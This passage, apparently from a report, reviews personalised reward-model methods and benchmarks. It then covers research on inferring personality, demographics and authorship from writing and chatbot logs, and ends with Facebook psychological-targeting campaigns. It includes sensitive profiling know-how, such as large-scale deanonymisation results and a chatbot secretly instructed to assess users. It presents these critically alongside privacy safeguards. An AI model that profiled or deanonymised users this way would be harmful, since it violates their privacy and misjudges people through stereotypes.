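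Kim and Kim propose checking the encoder by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in all of a user's comparisons, which should produce a very different vector. The means roughly changed sign in runs that worked and barely moved in runs that failed. Their version of VPL also trains on an invented opposite of each user and penalises the encoder if the two users' vectors don't mirror each other. It reached 62.2% on the four types.

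### Comparisons in the prompt

A language model can also take a user's earlier comparisons as part of its prompt. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this in *FSPO*. At each step, the training program picks a user, puts several of that user's comparisons in the prompt and adjusts the model to predict another of their choices. Once the model has been trained on many users, its weights stay fixed, and a new user only has to supply some comparisons.

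FSPO needs no separate reward model. As in DPO, the reward for an answer is β × log(π/π_ref), where β is a scaling constant, π is the trained model's probability of writing the answer given the user's comparisons, and π_ref is the original model's probability. In an optional step, the model writes a readable description of the user before it answers.

Singh and colleagues point out that N choices between two answers can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of user. Eight choices could in theory distinguish 256 kinds, but inconsistent choices and overlapping questions greatly reduce that number.

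To get enough data, the researchers had language models play artificial users and generate over a million preferences. If a persona's description didn't settle a choice, the researchers added details until it did, so that the same persona wouldn't want vegan cakes in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. Consistent personas make patterns easier to learn, but many real people like both vegan cakes and steakhouses.

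FSPO nevertheless worked on real people. In a study with 11 questions, 50 participants preferred its answers to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on sample answers 72% of the time. Part of the gain may have come from preference training in general. On artificial users, FSPO beat the original model in 83% of cases, compared with 72% for ordinary preference training, but the human study did not include a model with ordinary preference training. FSPO also did less well with unfamiliar tastes. When it wrote reviews after eight comparisons, its win rate was 80% for the kinds of user it had trained on and 74% for users whose tastes were a mix of those kinds.

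A reward model that has a user's comparisons in its prompt may not use the information about which answers the user chose. Wang and colleagues trained reward models of this kind, then reversed the user's choices in the prompt. About 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same, although the reversed choices described a person with the opposite tastes. Including the comparisons had raised accuracy on one set of training examples from 48% to 97%, so the models did use them, perhaps through shortcuts such as which questions the user had asked before. The experiment used models with about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Larger models might do better, which any developer can check with the same test.

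The alternative that Wang and colleagues propose stores the comparisons in a small set of temporary weights. In a simplified version of the model, the reward for a new answer changes by

c × Σ (k⁺ − k⁻) · k

Here k is a list of numbers representing the new answer, k⁺ and k⁻ represent the chosen and rejected answers in one past comparison, c is a constant, and the sum runs over all the user's past comparisons. The new answer gains reward if it resembles answers the user chose and loses reward if it resembles answers the user rejected. Reversing all the choices turns every gain into an equal loss. In the experiments, reversal changed 78% of the correct predictions. The method scored answers six to ten times faster than fine-tuning for each user.

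### Learning a good starting point

In January 2026, Cai, Li and colleagues returned to weighted sums in *One Adapts to Any* and asked which weights the system should start from. If the starting weights are good, a small adjustment may be enough to fit a new user. Their approach is a form of meta-learning, which trains a model on the task of adapting.

Training has an inner and an outer loop. The inner loop takes a training user, starts from shared weights w₀ and adjusts them to fit a few of that user's comparisons:

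w_u = w₀ − α∇L_u(w₀)

L_u is the error on those comparisons, ∇L_u is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and α is the step size. The outer loop then measures the error of w_u on other comparisons by the same user, and adjusts both w₀ and the shared features to make that error smaller next time. For a new user, the system only has to run the inner loop.

The outer loop also gives more weight to people whom the model predicts badly. It multiplies each user's error L by 1 / (1 + e^−((L − τ)/γ)), where τ is the median error in the group and γ controls how sharply the weight rises as L passes τ. The researchers found that concentrating on the worst-served 10% of users made the average worse and didn't help those users either.

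The learned starting point mattered more than any other part of the design. On PRISM, accuracy was about 65% with it and 63% when the system fitted each user's weights independently. A single reward model shared by all users scored 64.4%, so independent fitting did worse than no personalisation. Even with the full method, accuracy for the worst-served tenth of users was only about 38%. Some of that is due to chance, since each user had only a few test conversations and the researchers identified the worst-served group from the results. But the model clearly does often pick the wrong answer for some users, which the average doesn't show.

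*PerSPL* (2026) supplements a user's few comparisons with a shared pool of unlabelled answers. The reward model predicts which of these the user would like, then trains on its own predictions along with the user's real choices. Since scores for different prompts can't be compared directly, *PerSPL* also learns a separate conversion from scores to probabilities for each user. The danger is that a wrong early prediction can become training data for later ones.

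### Gains over a single shared reward

The reported gains depend heavily on whose choices the researchers predicted. The figures below are the percentage of unseen choices each reward model predicted correctly.

| Study and method | Users | Shared reward | Personalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues, weighted sum | PRISM participants | 62.5% | 71.0% |
| Cai and colleagues, re-run of that weighted sum | PRISM participants | 64.4% | 63.0% |
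| Cai and colleagues, meta-learning | PRISM participants | 64.4% | 65.3% |
| Cai and colleagues, meta-learning | 40 people who compared summaries | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Kim and Kim, improved VPL | Four artificial types | 57.4% | 62.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, temporary weights | Two artificial types | 49.9% | 75.4% |

The only large gain on real people is the 8.5 points that Bose and colleagues reported, and it disappeared when Cai and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same dataset, also averaging over 20 random splits of the users. VPL scored 64.3%, level with the shared reward. The gain from meta-learning is also small, and some of it came from a newer underlying reward model. With the older model that most of the rival methods used, meta-learning scored 64.9%, half a point above the shared reward. Eldagla and colleagues likewise found no reliable gain on PRISM, even with a different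 method, so developers have little reason to expect a score of 71%.

Personalisation produces larger gains with artificial users partly because they are built to disagree more. Suppose users split evenly on a fraction d of the comparisons and all agree on the rest. A perfect shared reward model then predicts 1 − d/2 of their choices correctly. That is 50% if users disagree about every pair, which leaves a lot of room for personalisation, but 95% if they disagree about only 10% of pairs.

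Results can differ widely even on the same dataset. PersonalLLM simulates users by mixing the scores of ten existing reward models. A shared reward predicted 92.4% of these users' choices in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* but only 49% in one of Wang and colleagues' tests, presumably because the papers built their users and pairs differently. When a paper reports a large gain, the first number to check is therefore the accuracy of the shared reward.

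### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* tests whether a reward model can identify which of two good answers meets a particular person's needs. It contains 2,830 questions, each from a different user, about arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, or society and culture. Every question comes with a rubric, a list of about five things the user wanted the answer to address. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that followed the rubric and one that deliberately avoided it.

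Human raters then scored both answers out of 5. The preferred answers averaged about 4.9 for meeting the rubric, and the others about 1.5. The gap was much smaller for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, where the preferred answers averaged 4.9 to 5.0 and the others 4.3 to 4.7. Classifiers given only stylistic features, such as sentence length and common function words, identified the preferred answer at most 65% of the time.

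Gemini 3 Flash achieved the best result, 75.94%, on the lifestyle questions without any information about the user. It saw only the question and the two answers, so its score mostly reflects how far one person's wishes overlap with what people want in general. The small gap in quality between the answers may have helped, and so may the fact that Gemini had written them. When the researchers gave it the rubric, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%. Such a model can therefore easily recognise a suitable answer once it knows what the user wants, but has difficulty working out what that is.

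Adding a user's past questions directly to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. When another model first turned the history into a predicted rubric, accuracy recovered and often rose above the original level. This suggests that a system should work out what the history implies for the current question before it scores any answers.

The benchmark's results for trained personalised models are hard to interpret. Without user profiles, VPL scored 58% to 67% and PAL about 50% on an 8-billion-parameter model, where a shared reward scored 58% to 61%. But a shared reward on a related 3-billion-parameter model scored higher than all of these, at 69% to 71%. The researchers also had to change VPL and PAL considerably, because each user has only one question. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) describes the same obstacle in LaMP-QA, the source of the benchmark's questions. LaMP-QA's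 users have a history but no recorded preferences, so methods that need a user's comparisons can't be applied to them.

For the same reason, *Personalized RewardBench* can't show whether a reward model improves as it learns more of one person's choices. A high score doesn't guarantee better answers in practice either. When six general reward models each had to pick the best of 16 answers, the one with the lowest benchmark accuracy ranked second for the quality of its selections.

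### Choosing what to learn from

Developers can collect evidence of a user's preferences from several sources. The ratings in this table are judgements, since the method papers don't compare these sources on the same users.

| Source | Effort for the user | Noise | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit comparisons | Moderate, because the user must read two answers | Low if the answers differ clearly, higher for near-ties | Low, because the user knows what they are revealing |
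| Ratings | Low, often a single click | High, because people use scales differently and may rate only extremes | Low |
| Edits | None if the user would have edited anyway, otherwise high | Moderate, because an edit may correct a fact and reveal no taste | Moderate to high, because drafts can contain private text |
| Inferred traits | None | High, because both the trait and its link to preferences are uncertain | High, because the user never stated them |

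Explicit comparisons suit all the designs above, but few people will make dozens of them. Poddar and colleagues imagined a short survey in which a new user answers between two and eight questions. Kim and Kim concede that even this sort of request can burden users and may seem unnecessary to them. Asking only about pairs of answers that people disagree about would save effort. The system can also derive comparisons from ratings, but only between scores that the same person gave to answers to the same prompt.

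An edit is also a comparison, in which the user prefers the final version to the draft. Unlike a simple choice between two answers, it shows exactly what the user changed. If Maya repeatedly cuts the opening pleasantries from drafted emails, the system can learn this without asking her. But if she changes "Thursday" to "Friday", she has only corrected the date. Singh and colleagues regard explicit corrections as too expensive to rely on at scale. Corrections make most sense in a drafting tool, where people edit the text anyway.

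Inferred traits require no effort from the user, but they probably add little once direct preferences are available. In the earlier example, suppose that 60% of people who like detailed answers score high on conscientiousness, compared with 40% of those who like short ones. These invented figures describe a fairly strong link. A high score would raise the probability that a new user likes detail from 40% to 50%. After the user has picked two detailed answers, the same score would raise it only from 98.2% to 98.8%.

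A single choice multiplies the odds by 9 and the personality score multiplies them by 1.5, so it would take more than five independent clues as good as the score to match one choice. A trait could still matter if the user's choices conflicted, or if the system had to predict a preference quite unlike any the user had expressed. The *PACIFIC* experiment makes the second possibility plausible, though it didn't measure users' personalities.

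None of the method papers tests whether personality scores improve a reward model that already has a user's comparisons. Bose and colleagues criticise sorting people by personality or demographics because members of a group can differ widely. A direct test would give the same reward model zero, two or eight of a user's choices, with and without a questionnaire score, and compare how well it predicts the user's later choices. Unless the score helps in such a test, a developer with no data about a new user would do better to ask the user whether they want a short or detailed answer.

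## Measuring what a person's writing reveals

The personality score in the last example came from a questionnaire. Inferring the score from someone's messages adds errors, so the inferred score is less informative. How much less depends on how well writing reveals personality, which psychologists were trying to measure long before chatbots existed.

### From word counts to language models

Early programs inferred personality by counting words. In *Linguistic Styles* (1999), the psychologists James Pennebaker and Laura King used a program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, which uses a dictionary to sort words into categories, such as first-person pronouns and negative emotion, and calculates the percentage of a text in each. In Maya's 35-word email, one word ("I've") contains a first-person pronoun and two ("sorry" and "pain") might count as negative emotion, so her scores would be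 about 3% and 6%. Pennebaker and King compared percentages like these with students' questionnaire scores. Students who scored high on neuroticism tended to use more negative emotion words, but the correlations were weak.

Researchers can turn the percentages into a prediction with a weighted sum. They collect texts and questionnaire scores from a group of people, use a computer to find the weights that best reproduce the scores, and test those weights on other people. The counts ignore context, so "Sorry to be a pain!" adds as much to Maya's negative emotion percentage as a complaint about back pain. Her text is so short that this one joke is enough to produce the whole 6%.

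Pennebaker and King's essays became a standard test. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 2,467 of them, in which students wrote down their thoughts as they came. The median length is 726 words. For each trait, about half of the writers count as high and half as low, so guessing is right about 50% of the time. Systems from before large language models mostly scored between 55% and 65%.

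A language model can take the joke into account, and it needs no dictionary. It can infer traits directly from raw text, as *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) explains. The simplest method is to paste in the text and ask for scores. For *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, Piastra and Catellani told the model to act as a social psychologist and rate each trait from −0.5 to +0.5. Researchers call this zero-shot inference, because the model sees no examples of texts paired with their writers' questionnaire scores. Piastra and Catellani also tried asking for a confidence rating with each score, but according to Di Cursi and colleagues, the ratings were unreliable and asking for them made the scores worse. The alternative to zero-shot inference is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on texts whose writers have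 filled in a questionnaire.

Language models seem to rely heavily on what people say they do. *LEX-EC* (2026) gives two examples from students who introduced themselves to a class. One was a software engineer who liked sports and spending time with friends and family, and the model predicted high extraversion. The other wrote only about work and courses, and the model predicted low extraversion because the post contained no social or outgoing language. Both predictions were correct, but the evidence for the second was weak, since plenty of outgoing people would write only about work and courses in a class introduction.

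### What a correlation of 0.29 means

*Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* (Peters and Matz, 2024) tested zero-shot inference on 1,000 adults who had used myPersonality, a Facebook app that ran from 2007 to 2012. The app offered a 100-question personality test and let users donate their status updates to research. Peters and Matz gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each person's latest 200 updates in batches of 20, asked for a score from 1 to 5 on each trait, and averaged the results of three rounds.

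The preprint *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) reports an average correlation of 0.29 between self-reported scores on five personality traits and the scores GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred from users' writing. The correlations ranged from 0.22, for GPT-3.5 on conscientiousness, to 0.33, for GPT-4 on openness. The preprint compares these results with an earlier model trained specifically to infer personality from the same kind of text, which had an average correlation of 0.37.

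A correlation is hard to picture, but it can be converted into the chance of putting two random people in the right order on a trait:

P(correct order) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula assumes that both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. For two people chosen at random, subtracting one's score from the other's gives one difference for the questionnaire scores and another for the inferred scores. Over many pairs, these two differences also have a correlation of r. The formula gives the probability that they have the same sign, which means that the model has ordered the pair correctly. At r = 0.29, arcsin(r) is 0.294 in radians, and dividing by π gives 0.094. Adding this to the 0.5 expected by chance shows that the model orders about 59% of pairs correctly.

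An estimate this weak is nearly useless for one person. Suppose questionnaire scores average 50, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) of 10. If the score inferred from someone's messages is one standard deviation above average, the best guess for their questionnaire score is 52.9, with a 95% chance that it is between 34 and 72. If nobody had read their messages, the range would be 30 to 70.

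The same estimate can be valuable to someone dealing with large numbers of people. A campaign might want to reach the most neurotic million people in a population of 10 million. A random list of a million names would include about 100,000 of them. A list of the million people with the highest inferred scores would include about 210,000 if r is 0.29. Nearly four out of five people on that list would not belong to the target group, but each message would be about twice as likely to reach someone who did as a message sent at random. At r = 0.443, the list would include about 290,000 of them.

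Averaging thousands of scores also helps with comparisons between groups because random errors cancel out, but systematic errors remain. In the Facebook data, women and men reported about the same levels of openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both gave women higher scores on all three. They also exaggerated a small difference in agreeableness and missed a real one in neuroticism. A company that used these scores to compare its male and female customers would get the same wrong answer however many customers it had.

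Human judges make mistakes about personality too. Peters and Matz had friends' ratings for 68 of the users, and these correlated with the users' own ratings at 0.30 on average, about as well as the language models' scores did. The sample was small, and each friend answered only ten questions. Di Cursi and colleagues describe a Czech study of 155 people in which participants' partners and two outside raters both judged personality better than GPT-4 did.

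### Why the results disagree

Published correlations range from below zero to above 0.7. Much of the difference comes from what the person was writing about. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, showed this by randomly assigning 566 Americans to versions of a GPT-4 chatbot that behaved differently. Each participant sent 15 messages and then filled in the 60-question BFI-2, and GPT-4 estimated their traits from the transcript.

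One version of the chatbot had secret instructions to work out the user's Big Five traits, and its conversations produced an average correlation of 0.443. The average was 0.218 for a second version, which tried to get to know the user but had no instructions about personality. The third was an ordinary helpful assistant, and its average was only 0.117, which corresponds to ordering 54% of pairs correctly. Telling participants to chat naturally or to use the chatbot as they normally would made little difference. Participants didn't know the purpose of the study, and they found the chatbot assessing them as pleasant as the one getting to know them.

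A chatbot that asks the right questions can learn much more in 15 messages than one that waits for requests. A request for help with a spreadsheet reveals little about a person, but if the chatbot asks how they spend their weekends, they may describe much of their social life. Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, also used guided questions, such as whether the participant would rather spend time alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. They found correlations from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. The study had only 33 participants, so the true figure for agreeableness could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.64.

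Language models can estimate personality poorly even when people talk about personal experiences. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, used interviews in which 555 American adults discussed recent emotional and social experiences. For the 518 who had completed questionnaires, the researchers prompted GPT-4.1 Mini, a Llama model and a DeepSeek model to estimate the Big Five traits. The best correlation between the estimates and the questionnaire scores was 0.25, for conscientiousness with GPT-4.1 Mini, and some correlations were negative. Yet when the researchers ran a related model, GPT-4o Mini, three times on the same interviews, it gave almost the same scores each time. A developer who tests only for consistency could therefore miss that the estimates are inaccurate.

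The questionnaire, the BFI-10, explains part of the weak result because it has only two questions for each trait. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same interviews, put its reliability between 0.43 for openness and 0.69 for conscientiousness. That limits the possible correlations to about 0.66 and 0.83. But noise like this would only reduce a correlation of 0.3 to between 0.20 and 0.25, and many of the results were close to zero.

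The type of speech may matter as well. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) prompted seven commercial models to score spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores agreed with questionnaires at least as well as several benchmarks, including how well people's self-ratings agree with ratings by others. Averaging the seven models' scores worked best. When people can talk about anything, their choice of subject may itself reflect their personality. The interviewees, by contrast, had to answer set questions, often about an illness, an injury or a dangerous job.

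### Fine-tuning and shortcuts

Fine-tuning can greatly raise the correlations. In the 2026 paper, Zhu and colleagues first prompted GPT-5 mini, a newer model than those in the earlier study, and found correlations between −0.09 and 0.16. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on data from 80% of the participants and tested it on the rest. In the better of two training runs, the correlations reached 0.718 for conscientiousness and 0.631 for agreeableness, but the model's estimates of openness were slightly worse than chance.

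A correlation of 0.718 corresponds to ordering 75% of pairs correctly and is close to the highest the questionnaire would allow. It may overstate how well a model can infer personality in general. The participants came from five studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, survivors of injury or trauma, first-year students and members of the local community. Each study asked its own questions. If firefighters rated themselves as more conscientious than students did, a model could score well by using mentions of a fire station to identify firefighters, without learning to tell conscientious firefighters from careless ones.

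Another result in the paper fits this explanation. A simpler method, which predicted the traits from embeddings of the interviews, did no better after training on 414 people than on 82. Such a method should need many examples to learn subtle signs of personality but few to tell five groups apart. The researchers suggest instead that it did no better because they hadn't tuned its settings for each amount of data. Reporting the correlations within each group would settle the matter.

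This table converts the main results into the chance of ordering two people correctly.

| Study | Text | Method | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Matz | 200 Facebook updates | Prompting | 0.29 on average | 59% |
| Peters and colleagues | Chat with a bot that assessed personality | Prompting | 0.443 on average | 65% |
| Peters and colleagues | Chat with a bot that got to know the user | Prompting | 0.218 on average | 57% |
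| Peters and colleagues | Chat with an ordinary assistant | Prompting | 0.117 on average | 54% |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | Interviews | Prompting | 0.25 for the best trait | 58% |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | The same interviews | Fine-tuning | 0.718 for the best trait | 75% |

### Real chat logs

None of those studies used people's everyday chatbot messages. *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) used 62,090 chats donated by 668 ChatGPT users, about 93 each. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to sort users into three levels of each trait. The model beat random guessing in several cases. The researchers highlight its result for extraversion in chats about relationships and personal reflection, where accuracy was 44% higher than the baseline.

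That figure is a relative improvement, so if the baseline was one in three, accuracy rose to 48%. A predictor with a correlation of 0.29 would place about 42% of people in the correct third. The researchers also looked at many combinations of trait and topic, and the highest of many results is usually partly due to luck.

Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reported accuracy of up to 61%, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many people were at each level of a trait. If 60% of users had a middling score, a program that always answered "middling" would be right 60% of the time. Desmarais also reported that the models did best on agreeableness and emotional stability, did poorly on conscientiousness, and improved with longer chat histories. The researchers considered the risk to any one user small but warned of "major risks at large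 scale", such as campaigns of political propaganda.

The ChatGPT logs and the experiment with the helpful assistant both suggest that ordinary requests carry a little information about personality, and that chats about the user's own life carry more. A personal agent with access to years of messages would have far more text than any of these studies did, but more text stops helping at some point. Most of the accuracy on Facebook came from the first 20 updates, around 340 words, and in the 2025 interview study a full transcript gave no better correlations than an extract of about 1,000 words.

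### Age, gender and country

Writing reveals demographic facts more readily than personality. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models the comments of real Reddit users and asked for attributes such as location, income and sex. The models' first guess was right up to 85% of the time. People who had read the same profiles supplied the correct answers, so the test mainly covered attributes that a careful human reader could also work out. It still showed that anyone with a chatbot could do cheaply what had previously taken a person hours.

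Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, ran a stricter test, in which the users themselves supplied the correct answers. People in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated their complete ChatGPT histories, about 1.24 million messages. About a third of the messages contained personal information, most often about jobs, education and daily habits. Only 1.5% of these messages directly mentioned the user's age, and 0.3% their gender.

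Zaman and Garimella then used Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, to remove every message in which users described themselves, such as "As a single mother". The same model read the remaining messages in 1,057 histories and guessed each user's country, gender and age bracket. They graded the guesses with F1 scores, which combine how often the model is right when it names a group with what share of the group's members it finds, and have a maximum of 1. The figures below are averages weighted by the size of each group.

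| Attribute | Always naming the largest group | Conventional classifier | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

For country and gender, the language model needed only the first 5% of the median user's history to settle on the right answer. It needed much more for age, and was barely better at predicting it than a conventional classifier.

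The score for country probably overstates how much of the inference was subtle. Brazilians often wrote in Portuguese, which almost reveals their country. Zaman and Garimella write in their introduction that they also removed names of people and places, but their methods section describes using name detection only to study what users disclosed. A question about bus routes in Lagos may therefore have stayed in the data. This matters less to a company that wants to know whether its filtered logs are safe to release, because its own filter could easily leave the same clues.

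### Errors that follow stereotypes

Accuracy differed widely between groups, which the averages do not show. The model correctly identified 89% of the men but only 50% of the women, and labelled 165 of the 360 women as men. It recognised 95% of the Indian users but 53% of the Pakistani users, and did not place any of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket.

Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations to find out why. Questions about Linux, software engineering or finance led the model to guess that the user was a man. It took advanced technical skill as a sign that a Nigerian or Pakistani user lived in the United States or Britain, and fluent English without local slang as a sign that a user lived in the United States. It also classified people with modern interests as young, including users over 45 who asked about 3D modelling software.

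A language model's explanation may not describe how it reached an answer, so the explanations alone would be weak evidence. The model's mistakes are better evidence because they cluster in a way random errors would not. When it named a country other than the four in the study, it chose the US or Britain 91% of the time.

These stereotypes often produce correct answers, because many of the men in the study did ask about software. Relying on them therefore violates the privacy of users who fit the stereotype and misdescribes everyone else. Suppose a Pakistani woman who works as a programmer asks her chatbot for career advice. If the system has inferred, without telling her, that she is an American man, it may quote salaries in dollars and leave out maternity rights she needed to know about. She would have no obvious way to tell why the advice was poor.

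More text may not correct a model that mistakes a woman for a man. If the model treats each technical question as further evidence that the user is a man, a long history makes it more confident but no more accurate. For the median woman it identified correctly, the model in the study needed 20% of her history to reach a stable answer, compared with 5% for the median man.

Zaman and Garimella compared ChatGPT, Google and YouTube histories as sources for such guesses about 212 of the Indian users. Chats were the best source for age, education and voting preference. Searches were better for gender, religion and income, perhaps because a search for temple opening times needs no interpretation. Gender scores were about 0.9 for both chats and Google searches, but 174 of the 212 users were men, so answering "man" every time would have scored about 0.74.

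### Identifying the author

Author identification goes beyond inferring traits such as a writer's age, sex or country. It tries to establish who wrote an anonymous text by matching it to other writing by the same person. The traditional method, stylometry, compares habits that writers rarely notice, such as how often they use "although" or put two spaces after a full stop. In *On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification*, Narayanan and colleagues (2012) tested stylometry on 100,000 blogs. Their program picked the right author more than 20% of the time, whereas a random guess would have been right once in 100,000 attempts.

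Language models have made it possible to match people by what they write about as well. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues had models extract clues from pseudonymous accounts, search for candidates and check the most promising ones. In tests that included linking accounts on the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles, the method found up to 68% of the true matches, with 90% of its proposed matches correct. The best older method found almost none at that precision.

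Both results depend on having other writing to compare the text with. A private email to a chatbot is safe from this kind of matching if its author has never published anything and no one else holds their messages. Anyone who already has a person's inbox does not need the matching, and few people have neither published anything nor left messages with others.

### Judging a claim about inference

When a study reports that AI can detect a trait from text, it helps to first ask where the correct answers came from. Answers from a short questionnaire can be noisy, which makes a model look less accurate than it is. If the answers came from readers who guessed the trait from the same text, as in the Reddit study, a high score means that the model agrees with those readers, who may share its stereotypes.

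Accuracy is hard to interpret without a simple baseline. Di Cursi and colleagues used one collection of Reddit posts in which 81% of the texts were labelled "not agreeable". A model that always gave that label would be 81% accurate but miss every agreeable person, so they recommend reporting results separately for people with and without the trait. In their tests, adding detailed descriptions of a trait to the prompt made the models more likely to label it as present, whether or not it was.

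A method should be tested on the same amount and type of text it will be used on. A result from 3,000-word interviews or 200 Facebook updates is weak evidence of what one work email can reveal. It also matters who wrote the text. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* describes a 2026 study in which language models came across as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than people. If Maya lets Gmail draft her replies, a personality test based on her sent folder may therefore overstate these traits in her.

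Explicit statements can make a test too easy, because a model that reads "I'm 34" can answer "25 to 34" without inferring anything. Removing every such statement is difficult, so researchers should check a sample of the remaining messages by hand. Answers can also leak through a model's training data. Pennebaker and King's essays are online with their writers' trait labels, and a newer language model may have been trained on both.

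Most of these results come from models that are old by the standards of late 2026, such as GPT-4 (2023) and Llama 3.3 (2024). A company that treats their poor scores as proof that its logs are safe could be badly wrong, especially about demographics and identity, where current models can combine many small clues. The evidence for rapid improvement is weaker for personality. GPT-5 mini did no better on the interviews than earlier models, although it is a small model and larger ones may do better. The text also limits accuracy, since no model can find a trait in messages that don't reflect it.

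### What removing names achieves

If names, addresses and account numbers are removed from a log, an employee who glances at it won't recognise a neighbour, and a thief who steals it can't search for a particular person. Removing them also prevents the simplest kind of matching, in which someone looks up a phone number in another database.

Removing names does little to stop inference, because the remaining text still contains the topics, language and local details that models use. The inferred facts can then help to identify people. Suppose a log contains messages from a million users spread evenly over 50 countries. Knowing a user's country, gender and one of four age brackets narrows the possibilities to about 2,500 people. If the user also mentions a job that one person in 500 has, only about five people are left. A filter that looks for names would have left all of these facts in the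 text.

Removing more of the text would protect users better but make the logs less useful, because the facts needed for personalisation, such as that Maya manages a team and dislikes long reports, also help to identify her. Zaman and Garimella recommend that organisations share conversation logs only under controlled access, with agreements that forbid profiling and attempts to identify people. They also recommend testing what a model can still infer after the filtering. A developer can do this fairly cheaply by running a current model on a sample of filtered histories from users who have agreed to reveal their age, gender and country. If the model predicts these traits much better than a baseline, the logs are still personal data in practice.

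## Weighing the uses and misuses of inferred personality

A company can usually make only a rough estimate of someone's personality from their messages. Whether the estimate is worth making depends on what the company would do with it, how much harm a wrong estimate would cause, and whether the company could ask the person instead.

### Claimed benefits

A tutoring system might adapt its explanations to a student's inferred personality, for instance by giving imaginative students the theory first and orderly students a list of steps. Personality matching achieved little in the experiment by Eder and colleagues, so there is little evidence that this would help. A student can also just say which kind of explanation she wants, and choose differently for algebra and history.

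Coaching software might remind a disorganised person of deadlines and reassure an anxious one. People who sign up for coaching have a reason to answer questions about themselves, so even a 60-question personality test is a reasonable request. Messages could reveal something a questionnaire misses, such as that a user who considers herself punctual keeps apologising for being late. But the software can mention the apologies without scoring her conscientiousness.

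It is also uncertain how much tailored encouragement helps. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write appeals to exercise more, some for people motivated by gains and others for people motivated by avoiding losses. Among 192 participants, a person's usual motivation did not clearly predict which appeal they preferred, and the study did not measure how much anyone exercised.

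The argument for inference is stronger in health screening, because people with early symptoms of depression may not look for a questionnaire. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, suggest directing highly neurotic people with such symptoms to self-help material or professional advice. They cite studies in which tailored health messages changed patients' behaviour, but did not test the idea themselves. Neuroticism is a poor substitute for asking about symptoms, since many people worry a lot without being depressed. Software that detected worrying messages could offer the user the PHQ-9, a standard screening questionnaire that asks directly about nine symptoms, without storing a guess about her mental health.

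Inference is most useful in research on people who can't answer questions, such as people who wrote diaries long ago. Mistakes about individuals do less harm in research because the conclusions are about groups, but they still weaken the results. Suppose questionnaire scores for a trait have a correlation of 0.3 with income. If inferred scores have a correlation of 0.29 with the questionnaire scores, and their errors are unrelated to income, their correlation with income will be only 0.3 × 0.29, or about 0.09. Researchers would need over 1,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it, instead of about 85. Inferred scores can also create false differences between groups, like the Facebook scores that made women appear more open than men. If participants are available, researchers can give them a short questionnaire so they don't have to hand over their messages.

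### Psychological targeting on Facebook

Advertisers gain more from inferring personality than a coach or tutor would, because they can't expect millions of strangers to fill in a questionnaire. Psychological targeting means matching a persuasive message to the recipient's traits. Matz and colleagues (2017) tested it in three Facebook campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people.

Facebook let advertisers select people by their Likes, the pages and topics that users had endorsed, but not by personality. The researchers used data from the myPersonality app to look for Likes whose fans scored unusually high or low on a trait. For example, people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted, and people who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverted. The campaigns estimated each person's personality from a single Like.

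The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to 3.1 million women. Some ads were designed for extraverts and others for introverts, and the researchers aimed both kinds at both groups. Matching ads led to 238 purchases, about 15 per 100,000 people, and mismatched ads to 152, about 10 per 100,000. The odds of a purchase were 1.54 times as high with a matching ad, although matching made no difference to clicks. Purchases were rare, but the difference would still interest a retailer, because each purchase cost about £8 in advertising with matching ads and £13 with mismatched ones.

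The second campaign promoted a crossword app to 84,176 people, using ads written for high or low openness. Overall, people were 1.31 times as likely to install the app after a matching ad. But the whole advantage came from the less open audience, where 0.96% installed it after the matching ad and 0.41% after the other. In the more open audience, the matching ad did slightly worse, at 0.48% against 0.53%, which may be chance. So the ad for less open people did at least as well as the other ad with both audiences.

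The third campaign used a games company's existing target audience, which turned out to be introverted. An ad that began "Phew! Hard day?" raised the odds of an install by 15% compared with the company's usual "Ready? FIRE!" ad. The gentler ad may have been better for any audience, but the researchers report further evidence that this was not the whole explanation.

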